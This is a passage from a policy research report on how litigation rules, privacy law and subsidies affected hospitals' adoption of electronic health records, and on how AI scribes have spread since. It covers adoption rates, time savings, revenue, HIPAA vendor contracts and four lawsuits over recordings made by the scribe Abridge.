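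The effect of a discovery rule also depended on the kind of lawsuit. Miller and Tucker separated malpractice payments for mistakes that an EHR might have prevented or documented, such as a failure to monitor a patient, from payments for mistakes where it would make little difference, such as leaving a surgical instrument in the body. In states where the first kind of payment was one standard deviation above average, the effect of a discovery rule was about 50% larger. They found no significant pattern for the second kind. This difference is what one would expect if hospitals were worried about the evidence in the EHR, and it is hard to explain by a general dislike of new technology.

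Two other checks support this reading. When Miller and Tucker reran their analysis as if each rule had taken effect one, two or three years earlier, they found no drop in adoption before the real date. The rules also reduced hospitals' purchases of software for ordering drugs and tests, which creates medical evidence, but had no significant effect on purchases of financial and business software, which doesn't.

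Miller and Tucker also looked at state laws that capped damages or changed how liability was shared, and found that these were generally unrelated to EHR adoption. So there is little sign that hospitals bought software in response to how much a jury could award, and they seem to have cared more about what opposing lawyers could find. This result also bears on whether doctors resisted speech recognition because they feared being sued.

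### Thirteen unequal rules

The litigation study has a stronger design than the privacy study, but the rules it lists differ in scope and content. New York's rule applied to the Commercial Division of its courts, which handles business disputes. North Carolina's applied in a single judicial district. Montana and Utah allowed electronic discovery but also limited requests that were too burdensome or expensive. Miller and Tucker counted all four simply as states with a rule.

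Ten of the 13 rules took effect in 2006 or 2007, just before the data end. Only Illinois, Texas and Mississippi had a rule for long enough to show whether the effect lasted. When Miller and Tucker left out Illinois and Texas, the estimate was slightly larger but significant only at the 10% level. They found no sign of the effect fading after a few years, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only three states.

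Including rules that barely affected malpractice suits should have made the average effect look smaller than it was, so a drop of a third is surprisingly large. Publicity may be part of the explanation. Miller and Tucker point out that when a state passed a rule, the local medical and legal press usually ran articles about the dangers of electronic discovery, and that their estimate includes the effect of this attention. The coverage could have frightened a hospital even if the rule would never apply to it.

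The rules mostly came from outside medicine, prompted by lawsuits involving banks, so legislators and courts were less likely to be responding to something already happening in hospitals. Miller and Tucker traced New York's rules to a case in which the bank UBS had to pay $29.2 million, partly because it had not stored its data properly.

### What $21 billion did

Both studies end before the federal government started paying acute care hospitals to adopt EHRs under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 (HITECH). Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* puts the payments at $21 billion. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used data from 2008 to 2015 to compare 4,268 hospitals that qualified for the payments with 851 that didn't. Among hospitals that qualified, the annual gain in adoption rose from 3.2% before the payments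 to 14.2% after. Among the others, it rose from 0.1% to 3.3%, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

The subsidies added about eight percentage points a year to EHR adoption, assuming that hospitals that qualified would otherwise have followed the same trend as those that didn't. That is around seven times the reduction caused by a discovery rule. The comparison is rough because the two studies define adoption differently, and because the hospitals that didn't qualify had barely been adopting EHRs beforehand, so the two groups' trends may have differed even without the subsidies. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

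HITECH also made privacy law stricter. It made business associates directly liable under HIPAA, and the revised rules that followed brought larger fines. Adoption accelerated anyway. Miller and Tucker had warned that fear of electronic evidence might limit the effect of the subsidies. It may have done so, but the adoption rate still more than quadrupled. The rules they studied are better understood as having delayed hospitals' adoption of EHRs than as having prevented it.

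### When privacy rules help

A provider can have an EHR without sharing its contents. Health information exchanges are networks that let separate hospitals and practices see each other's records, so a disclosure law should harm them most. Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) found in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* that the harm depended on the state's other policies.

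The researchers followed local health care markets from 2004 to 2009 and recorded whether each had a health information exchange in planning or in operation. States that passed privacy rules without funding or other incentives had fewer exchanges, which agrees with Miller and Tucker's result. States that offered incentives without privacy rules had no measurable gain. Only states that combined incentives with a requirement for patients' consent had a net increase, of 11%, in the likelihood that a market had a working exchange (Simmons, 2016, *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*, Carnegie Mellon University release). Exchanges in those states also reported fewer problems with privacy concerns.

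One explanation is that consent rules reassured patients and gave hospitals a clear procedure to follow, which made the funding more effective. Another is that states willing to work out both funding and consent were already more serious about exchange than the others. Alessandro Acquisti, one of the researchers, concluded that privacy regulation shouldn't be treated as a "binary, yes/no variable," the way Miller and Tucker had treated it.

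Later evidence on consent is mixed. *Opt-In Consent Policies* (2020) used 2016 data and found that hospitals in states where patients must opt in to data sharing reported more regulatory barriers, especially less technologically advanced hospitals. But EHRIntelligence's *Can State Policy Levers Catalyze Health Information Exchange Use?* describes MIT business school research that linked state data-protection policies to as much as 18% more participation in exchanges.

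Hospitals may also blame the law when their real reasons are commercial. In *Legal Barriers to the Growth of Health Information Exchange*, Mello, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2018) reviewed the laws that hospitals cited and concluded that many of the obstacles had shrunk or had never existed. Some hospitals insisted on patients' written permission before sending records to another doctor for treatment, which HIPAA doesn't require. Others feared liability if the recipient later leaked the data, though the government had said in 2016 that hospitals that share records properly are not responsible for such leaks. Mello and colleagues suspect that some hospitals used such worries to hide their reluctance to help competitors. Miller and Tucker similarly found that larger hospital chains shared more data internally but less with other nearby hospitals, possibly because they feared losing patients.

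Mello and colleagues regard differing state consent rules as the main remaining legal barrier, and they cite the 24% estimate as a rare attempt to measure such a barrier. So the mechanism that Miller and Tucker proposed probably persisted after the period they studied, but the estimate comes from a time when fewer than half of hospitals had an EHR, no large subsidy existed and many lawyers were unsure what HIPAA allowed.

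### A prediction for AI scribes

An AI scribe is more like the intensive-care software than like an EHR in one respect, because it saves a doctor the same amount of typing whether or not other hospitals use one. If privacy laws slowed EHRs by making them less useful for sharing records, limits on disclosure between hospitals should slow AI scribes much less. This prediction depends on Miller and Tucker's explanation, which their intensive-care estimate was too imprecise to confirm.

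A strict state disclosure law could make it harder to send patient information to the scribe's vendor, even when HIPAA allows it. The privacy study doesn't help much in predicting the effect of all-party consent laws, because those laws restrict recording rather than disclosure.

The litigation study applies more directly to AI scribes. If a patient's lawyers can demand a scribe's recordings, transcripts and unedited drafts, some hospitals will probably hesitate to buy one. Hesitation will probably be greatest in small hospitals and in specialties where lawsuits often depend on what the patient told the doctor, as in a missed diagnosis. The effect will probably be smaller than a third, because nearly all of these hospitals already have an EHR full of time stamps and have had years to learn how to respond to discovery requests.

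A hospital that buys an AI scribe may be able to delete the audio once the doctor has signed the note, though it could never delete the medical record itself. Fear of lawsuits might therefore have little effect on how many hospitals buy AI scribes but a large effect on how long they keep the recordings.

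## How fast have AI scribes spread, and which hospitals adopt them?

AI scribes have spread through American hospitals much faster than speech recognition, which fewer than one in four hospitals used even after thirty years. By June 2025, two years after some large academic centers began offering AI scribes to clinicians, most hospitals on the country's leading EHR belonged to a health system that had an AI scribe or was installing one. Regular use is less common, and in several large health systems clinicians have used the AI scribe for fewer than half of visits.

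### What hospitals have bought

The best national count of AI scribe purchases uses data from Epic, which sells the leading EHR. Epic's app marketplace listed 12 AI scribes in June 2025. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by researchers at Emory University, found that 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic (62.6%) had installed one or were doing so. DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations.

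This figure probably overstates how many of those hospitals had a working AI scribe. It includes installations that were still under way, and it assigns each hospital the status of its whole health system, so a ten-hospital system testing an AI scribe in one clinic would add ten adopters. The figure also leaves out the 3,777 American hospitals that don't use Epic. If none of them had an AI scribe, the national rate would be 27%.

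Epic's customers may well be unusual. Federal data for 2024 on predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating, show that 86% of hospitals in a larger system used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Use also varied by EHR vendor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*

Survey estimates of adoption range from a third of hospitals to nearly all health systems. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had generative AI built into their EHR, a broader category than AI scribes, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year (Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*). KLAS found in 2025 that 79% of the organizations it interviewed used ambient documentation, a figure that can include organizations with only a single pilot. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really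 using AI in 2025* adds that few had extended AI across departments.

### How much clinicians use them

Use of AI scribes can lag far behind access. On January 15, 2025, Vanderbilt's academic health system in Tennessee made one available to more than 2,400 clinicians at once. Eleven weeks later, 1,223 of them had tried it, and 20.1% of visit notes involved it, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026).

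*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) studied five academic centers and counted anyone with access to an AI scribe as an adopter. Only 577 of the 1,809 adopters (32%) used the scribe for at least half of their notes. The true share may be higher, because some vendors couldn't supply usage data and the data were missing for 452 clinicians. Excluding those clinicians raises the share to 43%.

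Large totals can also reflect light use by each physician. *Beyond human ears* cites a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in over 2.5 million visits in 14 months. That averages about 25 visits per physician per month, or roughly one per working day, although many presumably started partway through.

Use is much higher at some health systems. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 556 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system now have an AI scribe and use it for 64.2% of the notes it could apply to. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports near-universal adoption within 14 months among 1,868 physicians at a network of six hospitals, but it counts a physician as an adopter after a single AI-drafted note. After about a year, primary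 care physicians in the network were producing 80 to 100 such notes a month, and other physicians 20 to 25. Across the whole period, physicians kept the AI's draft in 29% of sessions.

Two national surveys found that just under 30% of American physicians used AI for documentation in early 2026. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% is for awareness or use of any kind of AI, and includes physicians who weren't sure which tools their practice offered. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 29% used AI scribes or similar voice tools, up from 20% in spring 2025. Doximity offers AI tools and cautions that its respondents may not represent all physicians. Use has probably grown since, as one scribe, Abridge, was in more than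 300 American health systems by September 2026. Use was lower among British general practitioners, 14% of whom used AI scribes in August 2025, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*.

### Richer, busier and nonprofit hospitals

The Emory researchers also estimated how adoption varied with each characteristic of a hospital while holding the others constant.

| Hospitals on Epic | Estimated share adopting an AI scribe |
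|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 70.2% |
| Government-owned | 45.0% |
| For-profit | 28.8% |
| Top quarter by operating margin | 67.6% |
| Bottom quarter by operating margin | 58.0% |
| Top quarter by workload per employee | 73.1% |
| Bottom quarter by workload per employee | 61.7% |
| Metropolitan | 64.7% |
| Nonmetropolitan | 54.3% |
| South | 69.5% |
| Midwest | 54.9% |

Ownership made the largest difference. The researchers suggest that some owners are more willing than others to pay now for an uncertain return. Only about 330 hospitals in the sample were for-profit, and if a handful of chains own most of them, decisions by a few executives could also explain much of the gap.

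Workload here means outpatient visits and inpatient days per staff member. The total number of visits made no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors, so adoption seems to depend on how much work each staff member has. Money also matters, but it doesn't fully explain adoption, because hospitals that treat many low-income patients were slightly more likely to adopt than others.

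These are associations from a single point in time, and some of the hospital data were years old. The model also includes no legal variables, so it can't show whether the law matters more to adoption than money or workload does.

### Why regional averages can't test consent laws

Adoption in the Midwest was 14.6 percentage points lower than in the South. This gap can't be attributed to recording law, because the study groups states into four regions, and each region includes states with different recording laws. The South, for example, includes Florida, which requires all-party consent, and Texas, which doesn't.

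If an all-party consent law cut adoption by 10 percentage points, and a third of a region's hospitals were in states with such a law, the regional average would fall by only about 3 points. Differences in local hospital systems or vendors' sales efforts, which the Emory researchers suggest may explain adoption in the Midwest, could easily hide a drop that small, or cause one where the law had no effect.

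Breaking adoption down by state would help test whether consent laws affect the use of AI scribes, but it would not be enough. A health system with hospitals on both sides of a state border counts as an adopter in both states or in neither. Counting installations would also miss any effect of the laws on how often clinicians use the scribe, so the test needs data on visits in each state.

### How much time AI scribes save

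Health systems often announce large time savings. Penn Medicine reports 20% less documentation time and 30% less after-hours work (Gamble (2026), in *How Penn Medicine is driving adoption*). Jefferson Health reports that clinicians closed charts up to 39% faster and did up to 16.6% less after-hours work (Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*). Because Jefferson's figures are maximums, the average clinician there will have gained less.

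Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because documentation time sometimes falls without an AI scribe. In one group of 3,442 physicians, time spent on each note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among nonusers, according to *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*. A before-and-after study of the users would have attributed the full 0.5-minute drop to the AI scribe, although their time fell only 0.2 minutes more than the nonusers' did. The gap was larger in a pilot described in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, where EHR time per appointment fell by 2.0 minutes for pilot clinicians and 0.4 minutes for the control group.

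Rotenstein and colleagues ran by far the largest controlled comparison among the time studies here. They compared the change among clinicians who got an AI scribe with the change over the same period among those who didn't (a difference-in-differences method). For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall. Their after-hours work did not fall significantly. Primary care clinicians saved the most documentation time, at 26.9 minutes.

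This study's weakness is that clinicians at four of the five centers chose whether to have an AI scribe. The method accounts for fixed differences between clinicians, such as typing speed, but not for changes that coincide with getting the scribe. For example, a doctor who signs up while trying to become more efficient might have sped up anyway. The two groups mostly followed similar trends beforehand, which reduces this concern.

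Randomized trials address this problem by assigning AI scribes by chance. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) gave 238 physicians in 14 specialties DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or neither for two months. Nabla cut the time spent writing each note by 9.5% relative to the control group, and DAX Copilot by a statistically insignificant 1.7%, according to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The margins of error for the two estimates overlap heavily, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is the better product. The savings were small in absolute terms. Physicians using Nabla saved 41 seconds per note, while the control group saved 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

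The Wisconsin trial randomized 66 clinicians to start using Abridge in one of three waves. After excluding some extreme measurements, Afshar and Baumann found that Abridge saved about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) of note-writing in a standardized eight-hour day. The reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant when they excluded outliers.

Much of Wisconsin's large apparent advantage over UCLA may come from its clinicians using the software more often. UCLA's physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits, while Wisconsin's median was 71% of notes. UCLA's net saving of 23 seconds per note comes to about 8 minutes over a day of 20 visits. If the saving grew in proportion to use, UCLA's physicians would have saved about 18 minutes a day at Wisconsin's rate. This estimate is rough, and Wisconsin's participants had volunteered, so they may have been the people the technology suited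 best. Rotenstein and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with clinicians who used the AI scribe for at least half of their visits saving 27.3 minutes.

Trials also test different products in different specialties and measure time differently, and combining them doesn't produce a clear answer. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, rates the evidence on documentation time as low certainty, and its pooled estimate is compatible with no saving. Judging by the better studies, clinicians who use an AI scribe regularly probably save 10 to 20 minutes a day.

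### Revenue and the 20% productivity claim

Rotenstein and colleagues found that adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks. At Medicare rates, the additional revenue was $167 per clinician per month. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) put the gain at $3,044 a year, or about $254 a month, at UCSF, one of the five centers.

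Aslim and colleagues, in a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, estimated that access to Abridge raised output by about 35 work relative value units per physician per month. The increase at UCSF was far smaller, at 1.81 units a week, or about 8 a month. Medicare uses these units to price a physician's work. A short, simple office visit counts for 1.30 units and a long, complex one for 2.80. Physicians received access to Abridge at different times and didn't know the exact date in advance, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting.

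There are good reasons to doubt the larger estimate of 35 units. Aslim and colleagues describe it as a gain of about 21%, but it is only 15% of the 226.8-unit average they report. The average physician in their data also used the AI scribe for just 29 notes a month, so a gain of 35 units would mean more than one extra unit per note, which is nearly the value of another short visit.

The researchers' explanation also accounts for only part of the increase. They found five or six more appointments per physician per month and about three more visits billed at the two highest levels of complexity. Even if all six extra appointments had been long, complex visits, they would have added about 17 units. Billing existing visits at a higher level could add a few more, but a substantial part of the 35-unit increase would remain unexplained. Abridge gave the researchers administrative support, which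 is a reason to want the result replicated elsewhere, though not a reason to reject it.

Aslim and colleagues argue that the shift toward complex visits reflects care physicians delivered, because fuller notes let them bill properly for work they used to undercode. That is plausible, but billing data alone can't show whether physicians coded more accurately, treated sicker patients or wrote notes that made ordinary visits look complicated. The difference matters if the government later alleges billing fraud. At UCSF, insurers did not deny more claims from adopters, but Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the extra units came from more care, more accurate coding or upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the clinician provided.

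### Why hospitals buy them anyway

An extra $167 a month is a modest return, so revenue probably isn't the only reason AI scribes have spread so fast. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, attributes their uptake largely to clinicians who want relief from documentation. At Vanderbilt, 90.9% of survey respondents said they would be disappointed to lose their scribe, but only 22.1% of the clinicians surveyed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. Hospitals, by contrast, were more enthusiastic than doctors about front-end speech recognition.

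Clinicians seem to value AI scribes for more than the time they save. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* studied 263 clinicians at six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That study had no randomized control group, but Consultant360 reports that the Wisconsin trial also found less exhaustion and disengagement, with no significant gain in professional fulfillment. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-center study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings were unlikely to fully explain the reductions in burnout found in earlier research. Ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed after the trial described paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain. Clinicians in these studies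 knew they had the AI scribe, so their expectations may account for some of the improvement.

Some hospitals also save money by replacing human scribes with AI, which isn't possible for hospitals that never paid for human scribes. Wisconsin had been paying for virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, for 250 clinicians. That number has dropped to 35, and costs have fallen by $4.4 million.

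AI scribes are easier to use when they are integrated with the EHR. In the version of Abridge built into Epic, the clinician starts recording in Epic's phone app and the draft appears in the patient's record, ready to edit and sign. Clinicians at Akron, by contrast, had to move each note over from a separate web portal. Integration also makes a launch like Vanderbilt's easier, because the hospital can add the AI scribe to software its clinicians already use all day. But Penn Medicine's leaders told Gamble that lasting adoption depended more on changing how practices worked than on the technology, and they coached skeptical clinicians in person.

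When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them more likely to adopt AI, they put clear liability rules first. Because all seven options were regulatory, the ranking doesn't show whether liability matters more to physicians than workload or cost. The question also covered AI in general, and physicians may worry much more about being sued over a diagnostic tool than over a note they can correct.

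Large public buyers have entered the market. Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, describes a contract that lets Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centers order AI scribes from several competing vendors over five years. The contract caps total orders across all vendors at $775.72 million, so actual spending could be much lower. Abridge, one of the vendors, was already in use at more than 75 of the VA's 170 medical centers after a pilot, and it ran on both EHR systems the VA uses.

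In 2006 the VA's inspector general wanted the agency to bring transcription in-house, partly to protect veterans' privacy. Twenty years later, the VA allows an outside company to process recordings of veterans' appointments in a commercial cloud, under a security authorization and strict access controls.

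## Do privacy and recording laws slow AI scribes?

Privacy and recording laws have probably not slowed AI scribes much so far. HIPAA gives hospitals a routine way to send patients' conversations to a vendor. State recording laws are a bigger threat, because a California hospital that records a patient without permission can owe $5,000 each time. Since November 2025, patients have brought four lawsuits over health systems' use of the AI scribe Abridge, but none of those systems is known to have stopped using it. The suits mostly concern a failure to properly ask patients for permission, which a hospital can fix without giving up the software.

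### A contract in place of the patient's signature

HIPAA lets a hospital use patient information for treatment, billing and its own operations without the patient's written authorization. Under a business associate agreement, a contractor may also receive, create, store or transmit this information on the hospital's behalf, according to Lathrop GPM's *Business Associate Agreement Checklist* (2024).

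The hospital and the AI scribe vendor sign this agreement before the first recording. HIPAA then treats the vendor's work of receiving the audio, transcribing it and drafting the note as the hospital's own, so the patient doesn't have to sign anything.

In return, the vendor agrees not to use the information in any way that HIPAA would forbid the hospital to use it, with narrow exceptions such as the vendor's own administration. The vendor must also follow HIPAA's security requirements for electronic records and report any use that the contract doesn't permit, according to Accountable's *What is required in a Business Associate Agreement?* When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the information if feasible. Any subcontractor with access must agree to the same restrictions, according to HHS's *Business Associate Contracts*.

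The rule on subcontractors matters because a scribe vendor may rent its servers or its language model from another company. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, requires a vendor that knows of a pattern of serious violations by a subcontractor to take reasonable steps to stop them and, if those fail, to end the arrangement where feasible. The rule offers little protection if the vendor doesn't know about the violations. At UCSF in 2003, neither the hospital nor its contractor knew that a typist in Pakistan had the recordings.

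Whether a vendor can use recordings to improve its product depends largely on whether its contract with the hospital lets it use patient information to create de-identified data. The HHS sample agreement, reproduced in Very Technology's *HIPAA BAA*, advises the parties to specify this. If the contract allows it, the vendor can remove the identifying details and train its models on the remaining data, which HIPAA no longer covers. A hospital can refuse the clause, but its patients will rarely know what it agreed to.

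In 2020, Abridge said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from patients who had consented, according to Sisson's San Diego Union-Tribune article *Does AI belong in the exam room?* It was unclear whether the company also trained on conversations recorded for its customers, and it didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

HIPAA requires some legal work before a hospital starts using an AI scribe, but almost none at each visit. This fits the prediction, drawn from Miller and Tucker's work on EHRs, that limits on sharing records between hospitals would matter much less for AI scribes than for EHRs.

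### The security update that keeps slipping

HIPAA's Security Rule sets the safeguards for electronic patient information. HHS last changed it in 2013 and proposed a much stricter version in January 2025. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that hospitals and vendors would have to meet new encryption and login requirements and simulate an attack every year to test their defenses. Hospitals would also have to revise their business associate agreements and, at least once a year, get written verification that each vendor had certain technical safeguards in place.

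HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but now projects July 2027. It also moved the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The content may still change. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the EHR Association objects that parts of the proposal, such as the password requirements, refer to authoritative sources without naming any.

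There is little sign that buyers have put off adopting AI scribes to see what the proposed rule will require. By June 2025, five months after HHS published the proposal, nearly two-thirds of hospitals on Epic had installed an AI scribe or were installing one. The annual verification might matter more later, especially to small hospitals with few compliance staff and to small vendors.

In November 2026, HHS completed a different HIPAA rule, on care coordination and patients' rights to their own information, almost six years after first proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). July 2027 may therefore be optimistic for the Security Rule.

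### When the patient has to agree

A hospital that complies with HIPAA must still follow state recording law. In states such as Ohio, Tennessee and Wisconsin, the clinician's consent is normally enough to record a visit, while California and Pennsylvania require consent from everyone in the conversation.

Section 632 of California's Invasion of Privacy Act bans recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent. Besides imposing criminal penalties, the act lets anyone recorded unlawfully sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. The $5,000 is a form of statutory damages, which plaintiffs can claim without proving any financial loss, so it is worthwhile for lawyers to bring cases in which patients were upset but lost no money.

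California also has the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which restricts how healthcare providers disclose patient information. Where the act requires a patient's authorization, the form must meet detailed requirements, including font size, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A patient can claim $1,000 for a negligent release of information without proving a loss.

Patients suing over AI scribes argue that sending audio to the vendor is a disclosure that required written authorization. Hospitals have two plausible defenses. First, the act has an exception for companies that process medical data on a provider's behalf, which seems to describe a scribe vendor fairly well. Second, Maatman, Riley and colleagues explain that in May 2026 the California Supreme Court held in *J.M. v. Illuminate Education* that injury under the act depends on whether a company exposed medical information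 to a substantial risk of unauthorized use or access. A hospital that sent encrypted audio to a vendor under contract can argue that it created no such risk. Neither defense answers a claim under Section 632, which applies to the recording itself.

California has also passed laws on AI in healthcare, but they deal with other problems. One covers messages to patients written by generative AI, and another covers AI systems that pose as licensed professionals. According to Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*, lawsuits over exam-room audio therefore rely on the older privacy statutes.

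### Is the vendor an eavesdropper?

Another part of the Invasion of Privacy Act, Section 631, covers outsiders who listen in on a conversation. A participant isn't an outsider, and a tape recorder that a participant switches on is only a tool. Courts disagree about whether a software company is more like the tape recorder or the outsider.

Under the "extension" test, a vendor counts as its customer's tool unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, the vendor counts as an outsider if it is able to use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. Three federal rulings in California have adopted the capability test, all in cases about telephone calls.

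In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim against Google in *Ambriz v. Google*, according to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston did the same in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about software that takes phone orders for restaurants such as Domino's. The customer who sued had given her name, address and credit card details, and alleged that ConverseNow used such calls to improve its product. The judge called ConverseNow's argument that nobody has a privacy interest in pizza toppings "flippant," according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). A third case, *Valencia v. Invoca* in November 2025, concerned software that analyzes customer service calls.

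These rulings settle less than they seem to, because the judges were deciding only whether the cases could continue and had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. In *Taylor* and *Valencia*, the plaintiffs also alleged that the vendor actually used the data for itself, so both claims might have survived the extension test as well.

A scribe vendor that follows a contract barring it from reusing recordings should be safe under the extension test. Under the capability test, it might have to persuade a court that the ban removes its capability to reuse them, even though they are on its servers. The clause on de-identified data could therefore affect whether the vendor counts as an eavesdropper, as well as what it may do under HIPAA.

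The dispute matters less to hospitals because Section 632 forbids recording without everyone's consent, whether or not a vendor is involved. A hospital that doesn't get consent can lose a lawsuit even if the court regards the vendor as a mere tool.

AI transcription has fared better under federal law. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a caller to a dental clinic sued Heartland and its phone provider, RingCentral, whose software transcribed and analyzed calls. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim on January 13, 2026. The federal Wiretap Act exempts communication service providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the court found that transcription and analysis were essential to what RingCentral sold. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, note that the dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiff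 could refile. They expect such rulings to push plaintiffs toward states with their own wiretapping laws.

The exemption may not protect AI scribes. RingCentral carries phone calls, while a scribe records people talking in a room, so a court might decide that the scribe's vendor doesn't provide a communication service. Hospitals have a simpler defense under federal law, which is that the clinician agreed to the recording.

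### Four lawsuits over Abridge

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego Superior Court on November 26, 2025. de Marco, in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, sets out the allegations. Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp clinic in July, three months after Sharp began using Abridge, and learned of the recording only by reading the note afterwards. The note stated that Saucedo had been told about the recording and had consented, which Saucedo says never happened. Sharp allegedly apologized, and said the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. (A patient who wants to hear such a file may have no right to it, according to a Washington ruling described in AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.)

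The false consent statement is the most damaging allegation. Hospitals record consent in the chart to prove it later. If the software inserts the same sentence whether or not the doctor asked, the sentence proves nothing and casts doubt on the charts of patients who did agree. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order blocking use of the AI scribe without proper consent. Sharp has said only that privacy is a top priority and that it can't comment on pending litigation. Farley and Saladrigas describe similar claims about recordings and false consent entries in another California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*.

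On April 8, 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in the Northern District of California. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the two systems had no standard procedure for obtaining consent, no script for clinicians and no reliable light or sound to show that a recording was under way. The patients claim violations of California privacy statutes, the federal Wiretap Act and other laws. They want to represent everyone recorded without informed consent, including anyone recorded after refusing.

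The Sutter complaint is less specific than Saucedo's. It places the three patients' visits within the preceding six months but doesn't describe what any clinician said to them. The patients allege "upon information and belief," meaning without direct proof so far, that Abridge handled recordings for purposes such as "model improvement." Alston & Bird stress that nobody has tested the allegations on their merits, and there is no known ruling or formal defense from either system.

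The Pennsylvania case concerns Abridge and Allegheny Health Network, a system of 14 hospitals. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reported in November that the plaintiffs accuse healthcare providers of breaking the state's wiretapping law by using AI. The network belongs to Highmark Health, which also owns an insurer. When Highmark announced its deal with Abridge (2025), its plans included using the doctor-patient conversation to help obtain the insurer's approval for treatment during the visit. That could matter to a court because a patient who accepts a recording for the doctor's notes may not expect it to be used in an insurance decision.

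Pennsylvania courts have ruled differently in wiretapping cases about hospital websites that share visitors' data. One court dismissed a case because the plaintiffs weren't specific enough, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026). But another judge let a state wiretap claim against Warren General Hospital proceed, according to Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row*. Patients suing over an AI scribe may find it easier to be specific, since a recording of a medical visit almost always contains private medical details.

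The fourth suit is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent of two young patients whose care included mental health services alleges that the hospital never mentioned the AI scribe. The complaint also alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products and that the hospital didn't properly obtain parents' consent for that use. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools are secure and comply with HIPAA (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

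Ohio requires only one party to consent to a recording, which may be why the complaint focuses so heavily on what happened to the recordings afterwards. If that argument succeeds, hospitals in one-party consent states will be exposed to liability too, and asking permission to record won't be enough unless patients also learn how the vendor uses the data.

None of the four cases appears to have a certified class. Certification is a judge's ruling that one case can decide the claims of a whole group, and until then a suit is only a proposed class action. Van Alstin writes that the Dayton case has been "awarded class-action status," but no known court record confirms this. Certification would be unusual so early in a case, and the phrase probably means that the parent filed the suit on behalf of a group.

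### From $5,000 to $500 million

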